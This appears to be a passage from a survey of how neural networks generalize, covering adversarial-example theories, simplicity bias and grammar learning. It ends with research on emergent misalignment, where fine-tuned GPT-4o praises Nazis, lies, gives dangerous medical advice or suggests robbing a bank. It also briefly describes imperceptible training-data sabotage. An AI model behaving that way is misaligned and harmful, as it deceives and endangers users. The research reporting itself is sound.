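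Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as flaws caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. On this view, a network learns faint patterns that predict the label, and the attacker reverses them.

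### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it is still correlated with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

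$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both very useful and very easy to reverse. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a small CIFAR photograph. Each number averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the class from a single number is right only 52 percent of the time, but guessing from the sum of all of them is right 99.7 percent of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.1 toward the wrong class, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, guessing from the sum is right only 0.3 percent of the time. Under the definitions used here, the usefulness of the scaled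 sum falls from 0.94 to −0.94.

Standard training rewards a network for using a feature only to the extent that it predicts the label. It doesn't favor visible features, such as ears or a tail, over equally predictive patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues also calculate the vulnerability exactly for two classes that each follow a bell curve in many dimensions. In a direction where the data have variance $\sigma^2$, the extra loss that an attacker can cause is

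$$\left(\frac{C\sigma^2}{C\sigma^2 - 1}\right)^2 - 1,$$

where $C$ sets how much a change of a given size costs the attacker. If $C$ is 2 and there are two directions with a variance of 1 each, the extra loss is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the total variance is the same but the extra loss is about 36, nearly all of it from the direction with less variance. A change that is small in pixel values can be large compared with how much the data vary in that direction, and a network that has learned the data well will respond to it accordingly.

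### A dataset with only robust features

To test the theory on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relies mainly on robust features. For each training photograph, they recorded the activity of the network's last internal layer. They then picked another photograph at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave it the first photograph's label. Any features the network did not rely on came from the random photograph, so they were unrelated to the label.

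Next they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. The table gives accuracy on the original test photographs, with and without an attack. The attack limits apply to the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly, a limit of 0.5 lets each value move by less than 1 percent of its range.

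| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacks but resisted them far better than the standard network, so changing the images was enough to provide some robustness. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network, and later researchers took this gap as a sign that the theory was incomplete.

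### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, all, or nearly all, of the labels in either training set would look wrong.

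They trained new networks on these images, then tested the networks on normal photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

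Every cat in the new networks' training data was labeled as another animal or a vehicle, but the networks still classified a large share of ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

If adversarial examples are just flaws in one network, this result is much harder to explain than the first. A meaningless flaw in the first network would not help a second network recognize real cats, so the changes must have contained some information about what real photographs of each class look like. The last row is especially informative because learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. A network that learned from it that cats are called "deer" would get every ordinary cat wrong.

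Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the same result implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker could leave all the labels correct, change the training photographs too little for anyone to notice, and still produce a network that labels many cats as birds and many dogs as deer. Based on the figures in the table, the network would give the shifted label about 44 percent of the time.

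Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". A network that uses non-robust features classifies ordinary photographs correctly and is wrong only about images that someone has altered in a way people don't notice. The network therefore has access to features that people don't consciously perceive, whereas with color and shape, people and networks might just rank the same features differently. However, the relabeling experiment tested only networks, and a change that nobody notices could still weakly affect what people see.

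### Adversarial examples without useful features

The online journal Distill published comments and replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). One worry was that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. For example, an attack that turns a dog into an airplane might make the picture slightly bluer, like a sky. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that, for images with random new labels, such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy, which leaves most of it unexplained. Traces are also a less likely explanation when every label moves to the next class on the list, because the strong robust features then point to the wrong answer.

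Nakkiran's main objection was that an attacker can also find adversarial examples with no useful features in them. He trained a target network and ten others like it, then searched for image changes that fooled the target but not the other ten. Standard attacks that limited how much each pixel value could change fooled another newly trained network 52 percent of the time. His attacks fooled the target almost as often as the standard attacks did, but fooled a new network less than 1 percent of the time.

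He then repeated the relabeling experiment with both kinds of attack, moving each label to the next class. A network can fit this training set by using the hidden pattern, or by using the visible object and learning that cats are called "deer". On ordinary photographs, the first rule gives the correct label and the second gives the shifted one, so testing on them works much like testing on cue-conflict images.

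| Attack used to alter the images | Correct label (hidden pattern) | Shifted label (visible object) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Standard, limit on the total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on the total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When the alterations held no useful pattern, the networks learned from the visible objects and got almost nothing right on ordinary photographs. When the alterations came from a standard attack, the networks learned from both the hidden pattern and the visible objects. In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said that networks trained on their own relabeled images followed the hidden pattern more than the visible objects. Networks did the same in one of Nakkiran's two standard-attack versions, but in the other they followed the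 visible objects more. Which of the two is easier for a network to learn therefore depends on how the attacker alters the images.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had claimed only that enough of them come from useful features that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why attacks transfer. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, reversing those features fools both. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

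Another objection, from Nakkiran, was that the definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, if the corner pixel is black in every photograph, adding a thousand times its brightness to a robust feature produces a new feature with the same values on real photographs. But an attacker can change the new feature completely with a tiny change to that pixel. Ilyas and colleagues conceded a similar point, which they credited to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They replied that such constructions can't explain their experiments, since a network that had learned only about the corner pixel would not recognize ordinary photographs. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

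### Two kinds of adversarial example

In 2023, Ang Li and others questioned whether non-robust features remain useful under other training methods. The networks in the relabeling experiments had different architectures, but they all learned from labeled images in the standard way. If a feature helps only networks trained that way, its usefulness may depend as much on the training method as on the photographs.

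In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and then tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different starting weights. They took an alteration to involve features of the data if it also changed the copies' outputs, and called it a bug if it hardly changed them. They set the cutoffs relative to the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes.

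When pixel values could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, about 40 percent of the successful attacks on a standard network moved the copies less than a tenth as far as that typical difference. At 8 levels, only 0.2 percent did. Weak attacks thus often rely on bugs, while stronger ones mostly use features. The bugs were also easy to disrupt. Mild flips, crops, rotations and color changes restored the right answer in 86 percent of these cases, whereas 95 percent of ordinary adversarial examples were still misclassified.

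Crawford and colleagues also examined why a dataset of "robust" images gives less protection than adversarial training. In their version, with changes of up to 8 levels, an adversarially trained network got 61.6 percent of attacked images right, and a network trained on the robust images got 2 percent right. Most of the successful attacks on the second network used features rather than bugs, so it had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues explain that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. This weakens the claim that the vulnerability is mainly a property of the data.

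Adversarial training is still only a partial defense. The same adversarially trained network classified 87.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for the standard one, and its accuracy fell to 14.2 percent when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 16 levels. Crawford and colleagues trained it to study attacks rather than to set a record, but its results fit the usual pattern, in which adversarial training lowers accuracy somewhat and protects only against small changes.

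### Features that share neurons

Another explanation involves how networks store information. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has neurons, so features share neurons, which is called superposition. This works well when most features are absent from any given input, but features that share neurons can interfere with each other.

Suppose a network has to decide which of four classes, A to D, has the most evidence in the input, but has only two neurons to hold the answer. The first neuron could hold the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the second could hold B minus D. The table shows made-up values for the evidence before and after an attack that changes each value by 0.26.

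| | A | B | C | D | First neuron (A − C) | Second neuron (B − D) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| After | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 | B |

Class A still has the most evidence after the attack, so B is the wrong answer. Half of the shift from A to B came from changing the evidence for C and D, which is irrelevant to the choice between A and B. A network with four separate neurons would still have answered A.

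Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks with such a bottleneck. When the network's score for a class is the match between its internal activity and a vector $\mathbf{w}$ for that class, the most effective attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

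$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j).$$

The attacks that projected gradient descent found matched this prediction closely, scoring between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues then found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on small photographs.

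They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and as an addition to the earlier explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives superposition a more central role. The paper argues that networks can learn to suppress the small amounts of interference that ordinary inputs cause, but that an attacker can activate many interfering features at once and pass the unwanted activity on to the next layer.

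If superposition causes transfer, then transfer is weaker evidence for useful features than Ilyas and colleagues and Crawford and colleagues assume. In the four-class example, extra evidence for C doesn't predict B in the data. But if several networks put A and C on the same neuron, the same attack fools them all, and the method with four copies would count it as using a feature. The relabeling experiment is harder to explain by superposition, since interference alone wouldn't teach a new network to recognize ordinary cats. When Crawford and colleagues checked their method against that experiment, networks trained on examples that didn't transfer got only 8 to 11 percent of ordinary photographs right, about the same as guessing.

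### Average and worst-case sensitivity

None of these explanations mentions simplicity directly, and at first the simplicity bias seems to predict the opposite of what happens. Networks favor rules with low sensitivity, and a rule whose output rarely changes should be hard to fool. But sensitivity, as defined earlier, is an average over all inputs and all single changes. An attacker looks for the worst change to a particular input. For a rule $f$ on $n$ bits, a worst-case measure is the share of inputs whose answer someone can change by flipping at most $k$ bits:

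$$W_k(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\,\#\{x : f(x') \ne f(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } k \text{ flips of } x\}.$$

The two measures can differ greatly. For the majority rule on 1,001 bits, flipping one random bit changes the answer 2.5 percent of the time, and flipping 50 random bits changes it about 14 percent of the time. But someone who can choose which 50 bits to flip can change the answer for more than 99 percent of inputs.

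The same is true of the 3,072 numbers from earlier. Changing each number by 0.1 in a random direction leaves the sum right 99.7 percent of the time, but coordinating the directions makes it almost always wrong. Coordinated changes add up instead of mostly canceling out, so the attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This advantage is about 55 for a CIFAR photograph and almost 400 for a 224-by-224-pixel color image.

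A rule that adds up many weak clues is simple as measured by average sensitivity, but it is also fragile, so a network can prefer low average sensitivity and still be extremely vulnerable. Shah and colleagues linked simplicity bias to vulnerability more directly, since a network that relies only on the simplest feature can be fooled by changing that feature.

A rule can also be fragile because it is too complicated. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule based on brightness tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After one pass through the data, the network had learned a robust rule. With further training it also memorized the wrong labels, and then a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image. In this case, stopping at the simple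 rule would have prevented the problem.

### Simplicity and robustness in CLIP models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested the relationship on CLIP models, which learn from photographs paired with text. They measured the ratio of a model's response to coarse, gradual variation in an image to its response to fine detail, averaged over many pairs of images. A higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias. To strengthen the bias in models built on ResNets, they smoothed the sharp corner of the ReLU curve. They then trained each model further on CIFAR-10.

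The table shows the results for the ResNet-50 version. The new photographs come from a separate collection with the same ten classes, and the attack is projected gradient descent.

| Activation curve | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReLU | 1.59 | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| Slightly smoothed | 2.01 | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| More smoothed | 2.24 | 91.4% | 28.1% |
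| Most smoothed | 2.39 | 92.3% | 26.6% |

A stronger simplicity bias made the model better on new photographs but worse at resisting attack, even though its average response to fine detail fell. This would be expected if average and worst-case sensitivity are separate properties. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer. When they weakened its simplicity bias by scaling up the signals between layers, its accuracy under the same attack rose from 22 to 33 percent.

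The pattern had exceptions. Slight smoothing made the ResNet-101 version a little more robust, but more smoothing made it much less robust. Another attack, which rearranges pixels without using gradients, gave no consistent trend. Chang and colleagues suggest that classifying attacked images correctly requires a more complex boundary between classes than classifying ordinary images does. If so, the robust rule people want is more complex than the fragile one that also fits the data, and a preference for simplicity makes a network less likely to learn the robust rule.

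The accuracies under attack may be unreliable, though. An attack that takes many small steps should usually do more damage than a single-step attack under the same limit on changes. In this study, the original ResNet-50 version was still right 88 percent of the time under one of the multi-step attacks, but only 54 percent of the time under the single-step attack. Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps and nearly the same limit, and their standard ResNet-50 was right less than 1 percent of the time. CLIP models may be harder to fool, but Chang and colleagues may also have used attacks too weak to find each model's worst case. Smoother activation curves give an attacker more reliable gradients to follow, so part of the apparent loss of robustness could come from the attack working better on the smoothed models.

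## Grammar rules learned from ambiguous sentences

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do", "can" or "will", to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" At least two rules fit this example. One moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Linguists call the first rule linear, because it needs only word order, and the second hierarchical, because it depends on how the words group into clauses.

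The two rules turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Only the first is grammatical, so there is little doubt which generalization people intend, unlike with the blue circles and red squares.

Children learn the hierarchical rule although they rarely hear a sentence that rules out the linear one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1 percent of speech to children. It also cites a 1987 experiment in which children from about four and a half years old consistently followed the hierarchical rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from facts like these that people are born with a bias toward hierarchical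 rules.

As with green and grue, which rule is simpler depends on the learner's vocabulary. A learner that already groups words into clauses can describe the main auxiliary briefly, while one that represents only word positions would first have to define a clause.

### Networks trained from scratch

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which rule networks learn when the training data fit both. They generated 100,000 training examples with a 75-word vocabulary, each with a marker indicating whether to copy a statement or turn it into a question. The statements to be turned into questions had either no relative clause or one after the main auxiliary, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly", so both rules gave the same answer. Statements with a relative clause attached to the subject, such as the one about the zebras, appeared only in the copying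 task. At test time the networks had to turn these into questions, and the first word of the answer showed which rule they followed.

The networks were recurrent, so they read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary of it. The three designs, SRN, GRU and LSTM, update that summary in different ways. Some versions also used attention to look back at individual words, chosen by location or by content. The table shows how often the first word was the main auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

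| | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the training task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Design details with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects on the results. For example, a GRU keeps its running summary within fixed bounds, while an LSTM does not. Adding bounds to the LSTM with attention by location raised its score from 5 to 43 percent. An unbounded summary makes it easier to count words, which may make a rule about word order easier to learn. Scores for SRNs with attention by content also ranged from 17 to 90 percent because of chance differences in their starting weights and the order of the examples.

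A second task showed that none of these networks had a general preference for hierarchical rules. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, after training on sentences where the subject and the nearest noun took the same verb form. Every recurrent network that learned the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun ("swim") at least 96 percent of the time.

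Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on tense. It received the correct grammatical tree for each sentence and combined the words in the order the tree specified. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5 and 7 percent. It learned the linear rule just as well when the training data required it, so its design did not force it to follow the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalizing as people do may require grammatical structure in the network itself.

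In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Jackson Petty and Robert Frank reported that transformers also strongly preferred the linear rule. They attributed the grammatical skill of large transformers to the amount of text used to train them.

### Longer training and a different objective

Both negative results depended on how the researchers had trained the networks. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, pointed out that earlier researchers stopped training once accuracy on ordinary examples leveled off. When Murty's team trained transformers far past that point, the networks gradually moved to the hierarchical rule. The average reached 80 percent on datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20 percent. Most runs with an intermediate number of layers succeeded, but runs with very few or very many layers rarely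 did.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found a second difference. The earlier transformers were trained only to produce the output sentence, whereas those of Murty and colleagues were trained to predict every word, including those in the input. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only predicting every word consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, this objective scored 76 percent on average, with some runs reaching 100 percent. No other objective scored above 60 percent on that task, even after a search over network sizes.

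The same change of objective also led a GRU without built-in tree structure to learn the hierarchical rule for questions, so architecture alone does not explain the earlier failure of recurrent networks.

To predict whole statements, a network must identify each verb's subject, which is most of what the hierarchical rule for forming questions requires. The linear rule may be simpler if the network only has to form questions, but a network that also models statements can reuse what it has learned from them in the hierarchical rule.

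A network can give the intended answers on a test while still containing the linear shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30 percent of the test questions, and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that draw information from other words. Depending on which heads they switched off, the remaining network followed the hierarchical rule either every time or never. In networks with several heads per layer, they could still find both versions at the end of training. But when they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training set, they could not find a linear version.

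### When the hierarchical grammar is simpler

To check whether the hierarchical rule really was the simpler one, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars that generate the training sentences and compared them by probability. For a grammar $G$ and data $D$,

$$-\log p(G \mid D) = -\log p(G) - \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is larger for grammars with more rules, and the second is larger for grammars that fit the data badly. This is the same trade-off as in the compression account by Marty and colleagues. The task was to predict verbs that agree with their subjects. The table gives both terms and their total for a varied set of 120 sentence types and a small set of 12. Lower totals are better.

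| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Linear | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List of memorized sentence types | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| Any kind of word after any other | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

On the varied set, the hierarchical grammar is the simplest, because a linear grammar needs many more rules to cover the same sentences. Transformers trained on that set almost always produced the hierarchical verb form. On the small set, the simplest grammar has no real structure, and the transformers got about half the verbs right and did not consistently follow either rule.

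The match is encouraging, but it depends on counting each sentence type only once. The networks trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 400 of each type in the varied set. The linear grammar fits those types slightly better (616 against 639), so it would have the lower total if each type counted a dozen times. Ahuja and colleagues counted types because they wanted to model sentence structure rather than word frequencies. They claim only a correlation between the grammars and the networks' behavior, and it is a modest one because it rests on two datasets.

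### Sentences that never become questions

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the data instead of the training method. They kept the ambiguous questions the same and varied only the statements that the network had to copy. Some statements had a relative clause between the subject and its verb (center embedding), as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others had the relative clause at the end.

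All 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions when the training data had no center-embedded statements, but runs strongly favored that rule when every copied statement was center-embedded. When a statement's relative clause comes last, the subject is right before the verb, so a network can predict the verb from the previous word. Center embedding puts the relative clause between the subject and the verb, which makes the sentence's structure useful to learn.

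The variety of sentence structures also affected what the networks learned. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than five different structures, the networks handled those structures but did not extend the rule to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99 percent of the statements had their relative clause at the end, more variety in the remaining 1 percent made networks commit to the linear rule.

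Mixtures gave unpredictable results. When a tenth of the statements had their relative clause at the end, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear one, and others kept switching between them. All runs scored perfectly on ordinary examples throughout, so the usual test scores would not have shown the difference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used the same task with 80 runs per setting and also describes two clusters of outcomes.

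Qin and colleagues think that mixed data, in which different parts favor different rules, also explains why transformers can take so long to reach the hierarchical rule. In their account, a gradual switch happens only with such data.

No question in the training data distinguished the two rules, but statements that were never turned into questions still determined which rule the networks learned. Someone who wants a network to learn the intended rule may therefore be able to add useful data even without examples of the disputed case. However, the networks were small and the sentences artificial, and Qin and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

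### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

Large language models are pretrained on an enormous amount of text before they learn a new task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how this pretraining changes the rule a model learns. They used RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion.

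Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes. In every training set, a surface feature and a grammatical feature both predicted the class perfectly. For example, the sentences in one class might all contain the word "the" and have a main verb ending in "-ing". Test sentences had one feature without the other. Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features gave 20 tasks.

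Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently favored grammatical features, and even that model often used the surface feature. The others mostly used the surface feature. Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the class, even after little pretraining, so ability wasn't the main obstacle. They needed far more text before they favored a grammatical feature over a surface one.

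The researchers then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones where only the grammatical feature gave the right class. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these sentences to adopt the grammatical rule. The last column of the table estimates how many more bits the grammatical rule takes than the surface rule, using the crossover formula from Marty and colleagues.

| Words of pretraining | Exceptions needed among 10,000 sentences | Implied extra length of the grammatical rule |
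|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 | more than 800 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 | 300 to 800 bits |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 | 110 to 300 bits |
| About 30 billion | around 0 | around 0 bits |

These lengths are rough, since real networks aren't ideal compressors and the thresholds summarize 20 different tasks. But in these estimates, pretraining seems to make the grammatical rule simpler for the network relative to the surface rule, as Marty and colleagues had suggested it might, even though the two rules and the training sentences stay the same.

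Pretraining also gives a network a history of using certain categories to make predictions, which is what Goodman's answer to the grue puzzle relies on. The network has used nouns, verbs and clauses to predict billions of words, so it needs little further training to learn a rule stated in those terms. Its simplicity bias is therefore partly learned from human writing.

The amount of training text may not be the only cause of the preference for grammar, because only one model was trained on 30 billion words, and its text came from a wider range of sources than the others'. The preference is also an average over the particular surface features tested, and it varied greatly between them. The models had little tendency to go by sentence length but a strong tendency to go by whether a sentence was capitalized like a title.

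The kind of training text seems to matter too. Ahuja and colleagues describe a study by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen, *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023), in which pretraining on speech to children produced a hierarchical bias with orders of magnitude less data than pretraining on Wikipedia. They also describe work in which language models learned a grammatical task from examples in a prompt. The models varied widely in how well they generalized, and those trained on code did better.

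### Current models and child-sized data

By 2026, large models were usually right about the sentences in this debate. Yang and colleagues built a test of nine kinds of grammatical contrast, with 500 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair is correct, and the other breaks a rule that children learn from little direct evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right more than 90 percent of the time on each of the nine. Three of the contrasts concern yes-no questions, and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, averaged 79 percent on those.

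This shows that GPT-5.4 has learned the English rule, but not that it would learn that rule from ambiguous data. Its training text almost certainly includes many questions that only the hierarchical rule can produce.

Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers on 10 to 100 million words of text similar to what children hear and read. A transformer trained on 10 million words, with no sentences that directly separate the two rules, was right on 56 percent of the question pairs, where guessing gives 50 percent. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61 percent on the same data, so the transformer's result is weak evidence that it learned a hierarchical rule. A transformer trained on 100 million words, including sentences that separate the rules, scored 52 percent.

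The artificial datasets may overstate how readily transformers find the hierarchical rule. They contain a few dozen words and many center-embedded sentences, while ordinary speech has a huge vocabulary and few such sentences. The two kinds of test also measure different things, since one has the model produce a question and the other compares the probabilities of two complete questions.

Built-in structure did not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues guided a transformer's attention with grammatical trees and, separately, pretrained it on strings of nested brackets. Both methods improved its grammar in general but did not consistently help with the nine contrasts. Children still learn most of these contrasts from less language than the models need.

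### When the trainer wants something else

The bias that models learn from human text is toward patterns that are useful for predicting text. It looks like a bias toward what people intend because the grammatical rule counts as the right answer in all these experiments.

In one task from Warstadt and colleagues, the word "the" and a grammatical feature both predicted the class perfectly in training, and the model with the most pretraining usually went by the grammatical feature. A linguist might want that result, but someone who wanted a tool to find sentences containing "the" would have a model that classifies the training data correctly and fails on new sentences. A model with less pretraining would have served them better.

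A model's preferences also depend on its training text. English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" Transformers trained on 50 million words of child-like text chose the correct sentence in such pairs 75 percent of the time, while those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia did so 51 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that "wanna" rarely appears in Wikipedia.

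Human writing usually follows the grammar rules that a trainer wants a model to learn, because the trainer wants the model to write as people do. But a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot may want behavior that is rare in human writing, and a bias learned from that writing could then favor a rule other than the one the developer wants.

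## Chatbots that generalize a narrow lesson broadly

Developers often adapt a finished chatbot to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specific dataset. They usually expect its behavior to change only on that job. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" describes behavior that conflicts with what a model's makers want, such as deceiving people or encouraging them to do harm.

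### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The training set consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After training, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original rate of misaligned answers as 20 percent, rising to 65 percent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

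The 20 percent comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterward because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6 percent is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved on questions of this kind, though most of the 48 were also written to invite bad answers.

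Two control datasets used similar coding requests. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers had the same flaws as before, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when trained on either dataset. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without implying malicious intent.

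Before publishing, they also put their result in a long list of possible experimental outcomes and asked other researchers how surprising each one would be. The researchers rated the actual result as highly surprising.

The training data also fit the broad lesson. All 6,000 examples are coding requests, so "write insecure code" and "harm the user whatever the topic" both fit every one, just as sorting by color and sorting by shape give the same result when every circle is blue and every square is red.

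### How well the result holds up

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other topics. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same topics did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

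The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Fine-tuning on written examples could pass on a bad character's whole manner of speaking, but a score contains far less information. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

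Results for open models are more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code, twice each, and compared every one with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than the secure-code copy in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, and the two that were more misaligned in both runs each have over 200 billion parameters.

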